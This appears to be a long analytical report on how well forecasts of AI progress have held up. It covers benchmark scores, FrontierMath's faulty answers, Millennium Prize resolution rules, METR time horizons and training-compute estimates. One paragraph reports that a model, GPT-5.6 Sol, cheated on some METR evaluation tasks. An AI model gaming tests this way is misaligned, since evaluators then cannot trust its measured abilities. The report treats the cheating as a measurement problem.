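| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
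| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

A RE-Bench score of 0 is the performance of the starting code, and 1 is that of human experts.

About four in ten respondents also gave an 80% range. Of their 684 ranges for the five benchmarks, 557 (81%) contained the result, which is almost exactly the intended 80% and far better than the financial officers' 31.5%. However, the 684 ranges are about only five outcomes, and the people who chose to give a range may have been more careful than the others. The same respondents did worse on AI revenue, where 58% of the ranges contained the result, and on public concern, which the median forecaster overestimated.

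The survey probably succeeded mainly because respondents had to look only about a year ahead. Most of the benchmarks also had a record of rising scores. OpenAI's model o3 had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, so people who answered after its release knew how fast the score could move. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3's release, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled.

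Expecting fast AI progress does not explain the respondents' accuracy. Those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Respondents' written reasons explain some of the misses. On Cybench, many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others argued that the test was hard but did not extrapolate its trend. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise, so they forecast a score near the maximum. On RE-Bench, a few predicted more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks.

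Some of the results are uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and other models from late 2025 might have scored higher. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after forecasters had predicted its scores. The OSWorld result in the table replaced an earlier figure of 66.3%, which Epoch AI may have used to calculate the coverage figure. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, but that year has a few weeks left.

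### FrontierMath and the error that halved the scale

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Tiers 1–3 range from advanced undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 is a small set of even harder problems. In mid-2025 the LEAP panel forecast the best score on Tiers 1–3, with these medians and typical 50% ranges from Murphy and colleagues:

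| End of | Experts' median | Typical expert's 50% range | Public's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% |

The result for 2025, 40.7%, lies just inside the typical expert's range and above the public's, which ended at 35%. More than three-quarters of the experts gave a median forecast below the result. Timing again made a large difference, because the best score was still 29% on 10 November 2025. If the question had resolved seven weeks earlier, the result would have been slightly below the experts' median.

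The LEAP panel was further off than AI Digest's respondents although it answered later, which may be partly because the two groups saw different baselines. AI Digest showed o3's score of about 24%, as measured by OpenAI. LEAP showed 19%, the best score in Epoch AI's own tests. AI Digest's median forecast of 40% was 1.7 times its baseline, and LEAP's median of 31% was 1.6 times its own. Both groups may have multiplied the number they saw by a similar factor, although the match could be a coincidence.

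The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 have a worse problem, which is that many of the benchmark's questions contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI had known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and had allowed for 10% to be cautious.

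A model that can only get credit on sound problems could have scored at most about 57% on the original test, or 67% if only a third of the problems had errors that mattered. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro that work out to about 50% of the original Tier 1–3 problems. If the maximum was 57% to 67%, the model solved between 75% and 88% of the sound problems. In that case, it had probably already reached the level that the median expert expected at the end of 2030, although its published score was 25 points below that level.

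Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar. Newer models are stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which suggests that the model can solve nearly all the problems in Tiers 1–3. But the panel's question excludes Tier 4, so this score cannot resolve it.

Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch AI alters problems, the Forecasting Research Institute is to commission an evaluation on the April 2025 version of the test. If it can't, it will resolve the question itself with advice from at least three specialists. The rule protects forecasters against a change in difficulty, but here it would restore the original test's wrong answers. Even a perfect mathematician might score only 57–67% on the original test, so the median forecast of 75% for 2030 would be too high. On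 the corrected test, the same forecast is probably much too low. The institute could avoid the wrong answers by using only the original problems that needed no correction.

### What happens to a range near 100%

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. LEAP's rules set the threshold at 90%. The typical expert gave a one-in-four chance of a FrontierMath score above 93% in 2030, so the top quarter of the distribution spans just seven points. If more than 7% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a very capable model can hardly score above 93%. The upper end of the range then depends on how carefully the test's makers checked their answers, which few forecasters would have considered.

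SWE-bench Verified shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Separate analyses suggest that 5–10% of its problems are faulty, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models that Epoch AI ran on it. The median forecast of 88% therefore left a model almost no room to fail on the valid problems. Errors in the test cannot fully explain the result of 80.9%, though, since models could have gained several more points before reaching the limit set by those errors.

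Measuring error in percentage points also makes forecasts look better than they are when scores are near the maximum. A forecaster who predicts 88% when the result is 98% misses by ten points, a respectable error in the middle of the scale, but expected the model to fail on six times as many problems as it did (12% instead of 2%). Small differences between models also mean little at this level, since a gap between 96% and 98% on the 285 private problems of the corrected Tiers 1–3 is about six problems.

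Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. OpenAI's figure for o3 was about 24%, but the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. Epoch AI lets a model run short programs while it works and stops it after a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A developer can allow more computation, or let the model try ten times and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. LEAP named Epoch AI as the resolution source, so Epoch AI's scores will be used to judge the forecasts, but Epoch AI could still change its limits before 2030.

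A further complication is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the original Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the other 53. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference, but with only 53 problems in the second group, even a real ten-point advantage would have been hard to detect.

### One proof and two questions about it

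In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents working for OpenAI showed that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company needed another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line.

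The median LEAP expert had put the chance of such an event at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Experts who gave higher figures often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics argued that the problems needed new concepts, which such models could not produce. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative work.

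The proof does not settle the panel's question, because the resolution source is the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. Under the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), it will consider a solution only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covers the same subject with quite different conditions.

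| | LEAP | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| What AI must do | Solve the problem or substantially assist | Solve it while "operating independently" |
| What settles the question | A credible report by the Clay Institute and, for assistance, the votes of five specialists | Publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal |
| Forecast | 20% by the end of 2030 | 26.5% before 2030, with a median of December 2035 |

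The OpenAI proof may satisfy the LEAP condition on AI's contribution and fail the Metaculus one. TechSpot reports that groups of agents pursued different lines of reasoning while OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between them. With that help, the AI arguably did not operate independently, even though it did most of the work. On timing, the proof could instead satisfy Metaculus and fail LEAP. A journal might publish it within a year or two, which is all that Metaculus requires, whereas the Clay Institute's two-year wait begins only with publication.

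The 17 forecasters on Metaculus gave their stricter condition a slightly higher chance than the panel gave its looser one, and for a slightly earlier date. The comparison is not quite fair, because they could revise their answers after the panel had finished. Still, it shows that a stricter condition does not always get a lower forecast.

LEAP's question can be read in two ways. It requires "credible reports" by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, and does not mention a prize. 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題* (2026), an explainer from a Japanese science site, says that the institute has described the Navier–Stokes problem as apparently settled and moved it to a category called "Active" in its list of problems. If that is enough, LEAP's question could already resolve as "yes" for 2027. If the institute must first apply its full rules, a "yes" is impossible for 2027 and doubtful for 2030.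 The only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the proof appeared.

Panelists had noticed the difficulty. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who helped write the LEAP report, explains that he took "solved" to mean solved under the institute's rules. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 figure was low because the proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count. Under his reading, 2% may turn out to be an excellent forecast of the question as written, even though AI found the proof more than a year before the deadline.

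Panelists who read the rules as Mayland did had to combine two estimates. One who gave AI a 40% chance of finding a proof by 2030, and the institute a 50% chance of recognising such a proof in time, would answer 20%. Someone who ignored the rules and gave AI a 20% chance of finding a proof would give the same answer. The September result counts against the second person much more than the first, but readers cannot tell the two apart from the published medians.

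A second proof raises the same issue. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that a computer has verified every step, but that the institute also requires mathematicians to understand and broadly accept the proof. LEAP could have asked separately when a computer-checked proof would exist and when the Clay Institute would recognise it. The first question would have resolved in September, and the second would still be open.

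## The length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasts of a test score lose their meaning as models get close to the maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure with no maximum, the time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it to measure how long a task a model can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR can only estimate time horizons from the tasks it has, and few of those are long, so forecasters have to allow for error in today's value as well as uncertainty about future growth. Even an accurate forecast may be of little use for judging how well AI does ordinary work.

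### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR first times people doing the task. It pays them extra for speed or success, according to a review of the paper on the website emptysqua.re. An attempt fails if the person gives up, submits a wrong answer or runs out of time after eight hours. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 70. If a fourth person gives up, the length is still 60 minutes.

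Models then attempt the same tasks, with no time limit. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is:

success rate / failure rate = (H / t)^k

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the ratio of successes to failures is 1, so the model succeeds half the time. At an 80% success rate the ratio is 4, so the 80% time horizon is H divided by 4^(1/k).

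For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR originally reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.82, which gives the rest of the curve:

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

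The calculation doesn't use the model's working time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The horizon is also not a hard limit, since the model completes some much longer tasks and fails some much shorter ones.

METR calculates a confidence interval by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all, and fits the curve again. It also redraws the families of related tasks and the model's individual attempts. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which shows how much the estimate depends on the tasks METR happened to use.

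### Why the best models have the widest intervals

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates using a larger set of tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the estimate for the later Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
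| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

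For example, suppose a model solves three of five tasks that each take a person 16 hours. Redrawing five tasks from these with replacement can give any success rate from 0% to 100%. About 8% of the draws contain only solved tasks, so they can't show where the model would start to fail. If the model instead solves 30 of 50 such tasks, 95% of redraws of 50 give success rates between about 46% and 74%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Shorter tasks help to determine the curve, but the upper end of the interval then depends on the curve keeping its shape at lengths that METR has barely tested.

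Adding long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty range. In version 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and had estimated the length of the rest.

Bootstrapping treats all these task lengths as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in them, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because using only successful attempts underestimates how long tasks take.

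The choice of how to score cheating can matter more than any of the factors above. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR said it considered none of these figures robust. An interval around any one of them would not include the uncertainty about how to score cheating.

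### How fast time horizons grow

The 2025 paper found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update gives several estimates, which depend on the task set and on the year from which METR fits the trend:

| Models released since | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
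| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. METR did not give intervals for the trends since 2024. The version 1.1 figure for 2019 uses the old estimates for the oldest models.

Forecasts depend heavily on the year in which the fitted trend starts. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If horizons double every 196 days, the best model at the end of 2026 will have a horizon of about 22 hours. Doubling every 131 days gives 45 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives 122. All three projections use METR's data but different starting years, and forecasters can't use the published intervals to choose among them.

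Growth seems to have sped up. Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's data accelerated by 40% in October 2024, about when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatic feedback on its answers. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The newest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. This is between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't evidence of further acceleration.

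Errors in task lengths affect the trend much less than they affect each model's horizon. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If METR overestimates every length by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with length would change the trend. This could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

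A doubling may also represent a large improvement at one length and a small one at another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes progress between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 look faster than it was. It cannot explain the rapid growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that every measure of AI has this problem, because none has units that always represent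 the same amount of improvement.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. Only a few weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

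LEAP asked about the 80% time horizon in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May and gave panelists a baseline of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a new record of 3 hours 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

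The forecasts seem to continue the old trend. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April and doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours at the end of December. METR had published estimates of faster growth in January, and doubling every 131 days would have given 5.8 hours. The panelists may have had other reasons, but anyone who relied on the seven-month doubling time, the best-known figure from the 2025 paper, would have forecast too little growth.

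The forecasters also had to predict a noisy measurement. Suppose a forecaster thinks growth could make the true horizon 1.5 times longer or shorter than expected, and that METR's estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and the range should extend by a factor of about 2.2 in each direction. The range should also be centred a little higher than the forecaster's estimate of the true horizon, because the question asks for the longest horizon of any model, and when several models are about equally good, the one with the luckiest result sets the record.

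METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If this is the 50% time horizon, it is about 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess.

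That figure also suggests that LEAP's medians were much too low. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. In early 2026 the longest horizons were about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, a ratio of eight. At these ratios, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly five to seven hours, compared with forecasts of about three and a half. LEAP also asked when a model would reach eight hours at 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the horizon is now five to seven hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

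These comparisons mix old and new tasks, which could affect how the question resolves. METR's previous change of task set raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, so a question about time horizons should name the version of the task set. It should also say how cheating counts, because the treatment of cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result by a factor of more than 20, which is more than a year of growth at the current rate.

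### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the paper with the same title, acknowledged that models could not reliably do even fairly simple computer work, such as a remote assistant's. METR wrote that it was unclear how the rapid growth related to real-world effects. Many people who shared the chart were less careful. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes posts implying that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

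Companies have since published figures on their own use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons for real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam derived these longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks.

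The 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, for example because an employee asked for something impossible. Suppose that 15% of requests fail for such reasons, and that a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on the rest, with the same k as GPT-5. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model must complete 94% of the rest. Its 80% horizon therefore falls from about seven hours to 80 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from 40 hours to 26.

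A comparison at 50% success is therefore fairer, and it still shows a large gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. METR's figure of a working week is 10 to 20 times as long. Success varied by type of work, from 79% on checking training runs to 25% on complex code for running models. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its system could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true if the longer tasks had clearer instructions.

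This is probably due in large part to the type of task that METR can score. A program can check most of METR's original tasks, and companies can use the same kind of check to train models. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR tested this directly in its November update. Models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports, however, that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor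 welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. METR says it has too few such tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them.

### Measuring models after the tasks run out

METR can keep adding longer tasks, but timing people on them takes a lot of labor. Three people attempting each of 100 forty-hour tasks would need 12,000 hours, about six years of full-time work for one person. Most of the human times in the new task set are therefore estimates, and errors in those estimates matter more as the share of measured times shrinks.

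Time horizons may also be less meaningful for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a month-long software project usually consists of many shorter pieces, which several people can work on at once. A model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size, so a one-year horizon would mean little more than a one-month horizon. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead. This may be a better guide to difficulty, because it already accounts for how much of the work can be done in parallel.

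Records of real work avoid the need to invent tasks. OpenAI's success rates for delegated research are one example, but only the company can check them, and they are hard to compare over time. If employees give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate can stay the same while the agents get much better. A fixed set of real assignments would avoid this problem. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Another approach, which METR mentions in a progress report for February 2026, is to analyse the records that coding agents leave of their work and estimate how much time the agents saved. Unlike a time horizon, such an estimate could be compared directly with forecasts of how much AI will speed up research.

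## Training compute and the supply of chips

Researchers who forecast AI capabilities often start from the computing power available to developers, because models trained with more of it have generally performed better. The industry's word for computing power, "compute", covers four quantities with different units and growth rates:

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training one model. Forecasts usually concern the largest training run so far.
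- The stock of compute is the combined speed of the world's AI chips. Analysts express it as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that performs up to about 10^15 operations a second.
- Chip output is the computing power of the chips that makers sell in one quarter or year.
- Operations per dollar measure how much computation a buyer gets for the money.

Spending and operations per dollar determine chip output, which adds to the stock of chips. A developer trains a model by using part of that stock for some months. Developers also use chips for experiments and for serving customers, so even a good range for the stock can give a poor estimate of training compute.

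### Early forecasts of prices and spending

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled when developers would have enough compute to train AI that could transform the economy. The model needed forecasts of operations per dollar and of spending on the most expensive training run. Two years later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put similar questions to its superforecasters, of whom 31 or 32 answered each one. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares the two sets of answers:

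| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

The gap in the first row comes mostly from the wording of the questions. The tournament asked about a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a half to a third of the usual price. Some superforecasters also used outdated data and predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. Cotra made baseline errors too, and the table uses a 2022 revision that corrected them. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the 2020 reference chip, large buyers paid less, and developers used about half of a chip's nominal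 speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections multiply to a factor of 6 to 14, and all of them concern conditions at the time of the forecast.

By Epoch AI's estimates, both forecasts of operations per dollar were already wrong in 2023. The superforecasters' forecast was less accurate, and Epoch AI's estimate fell outside their 90% interval. However, that interval describes uncertainty about the group's median, not each person's uncertainty, so the miss does not show that individual superforecasters were overconfident.

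Cotra's rate of price decline looks more accurate so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips' cost-effectiveness has historically improved by about 30% a year, which halves the price of compute every 2.6 years. But both forecasts run to 2050 or beyond, and Cotra considered this the least reliable part of the model, especially after 2040.

The superforecasters' forecast of spending was too low, and Cotra's was too high. By 2023 the most expensive run had passed the superforecasters' $35 million, according to Hadshar, but it was less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. That much compute would cost about $130 million at Cotra's price and $710 million at the superforecasters'. Cotra's conservative estimate of $300 million is between these figures,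 and $35 million is far below both.

The superforecasters' growth rate was further off than their starting point. If spending starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only about $300 million in 2050. The largest training run of 2026 probably cost about that much or more. Many superforecasters estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. Cotra instead estimated how much companies would pay for a transformative model and worked backwards. This method got the direction of spending right but predicted the $1 billion run too early. Of the inputs the tournament covered, spending growth caused the largest difference in the model's predicted dates.

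### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. Instead of extending a trend, they gave a range for each of the things that might limit it:

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
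| Power across linked American sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

For chips, they started from manufacturers' plans to expand packaging and memory production and assumed output would grow by 30% to 100% a year. They then subtracted the chips that other developers would own and those needed to serve customers. This left about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10^29 operations. That many H100s, running at 40% of their nominal speed, would take almost nine months to perform those operations.

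The data estimate starts with how much text the indexed web would contain, adds images, audio and video, and adjusts for quality and for how often a model can usefully learn from the same material. The range widens when data is converted into compute. By a common rule of thumb, a model should have one parameter (an adjustable number inside it) for every 20 tokens of training data, and training takes six operations per parameter per token. Compute is then 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. The upper data estimate is 50 times the lower one, so the compute estimates differ by a factor of about 2,500.

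Latency matters because training proceeds in steps, and each step has to finish before the next one starts. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount this stops saving time. A very large run would therefore take too long no matter how many chips the developer owned.

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times their figure for GPT-4. Power is the tightest limit at their central estimates, followed by chips, but the ranges overlap so much that chips or data could turn out to be tighter. A run has to stay within every limit at once, which lowers the combined estimate. If three independent limits each have an even chance of allowing a run of some size, the chance that all three allow it is one in eight.

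The figure of 2 × 10^29 describes what developers could do if they were willing to pay for it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dealt with what they might choose to do. It gave three scenarios for the cost of the hardware used in the largest run of 2030:

| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run | What would bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | AI progress disappoints, and investment levels off |
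| Median | $200 billion | Historical trends continue |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect AI to automate much of the economy |

These figures cover the full purchase price of a cluster of chips, which the owner can use for many training runs. Cotra forecast the cost of the computing time for a single run, so the two are not comparable.

Epoch AI checked its scenarios by asking 13 of its staff for their median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile estimates of investment in the largest training run of 2028. The scenarios roughly matched the average answer, but this is weak support because the staff work with the same data the scenarios are based on. A more useful check was to estimate how much electricity all the projected runs would need in 2030. The result was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios, so Epoch AI reduced the investment in both.

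The median scenario assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, but the largest known runs have grown more slowly recently. Our World in Data reports that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is now about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 47 times the figure for GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier, so the record has risen about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

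Compute for the largest training run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra to reach 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2030. Threefold growth would bring it to about 10^29, and fivefold growth to about 9 × 10^29, which is above the range that power at a single site would allow. The 2024 projection therefore remains plausible, but growth would have to speed up to reach it, so a forecaster should put the median for the largest run somewhat below it. This comparison is uncertain because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure, and an unreported run may have been larger than GPT-6 Astra's.

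### Counting chips from the outside

Chip makers do not publish a full count of the AI chips they sell. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that Epoch AI's estimates rest on financial reports and industry analysts' work. The basic method is to divide the revenue from each chip model by its price to get the number of chips, then multiply that number by the model's speed relative to an H100.

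Company filings give audited revenue, but they usually combine several products and leave out the number of chips sold. For example, a hypothetical maker that earns $60 billion from AI chips in a quarter sold two million chips if the average price was $30,000, or 1.5 million if it was $40,000. Estimates of computing power also depend on which chips were sold. By January 2026, Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the older H100 less than a tenth, so an estimator using the previous year's chip mix would have underestimated the computing power sold.

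Packaging and memory capacity set an upper limit on chip output. An advanced AI chip combines a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package, and only a few companies can make the packages or the memory. If packaging lines can assemble 750,000 chips a month but there is only enough memory for 600,000, makers can finish at most 600,000. Forecasters can use capacity plans to spot a shortage a year or more before it affects sales. The plans do not show how many chips will fail inspection, how much capacity will go to other products, or whether customers will have electricity for the chips they buy. Epoch AI now estimates how many wafers, packages and memory stacks the leading chip designers use, so forecasters can check revenue-based estimates against these figures.

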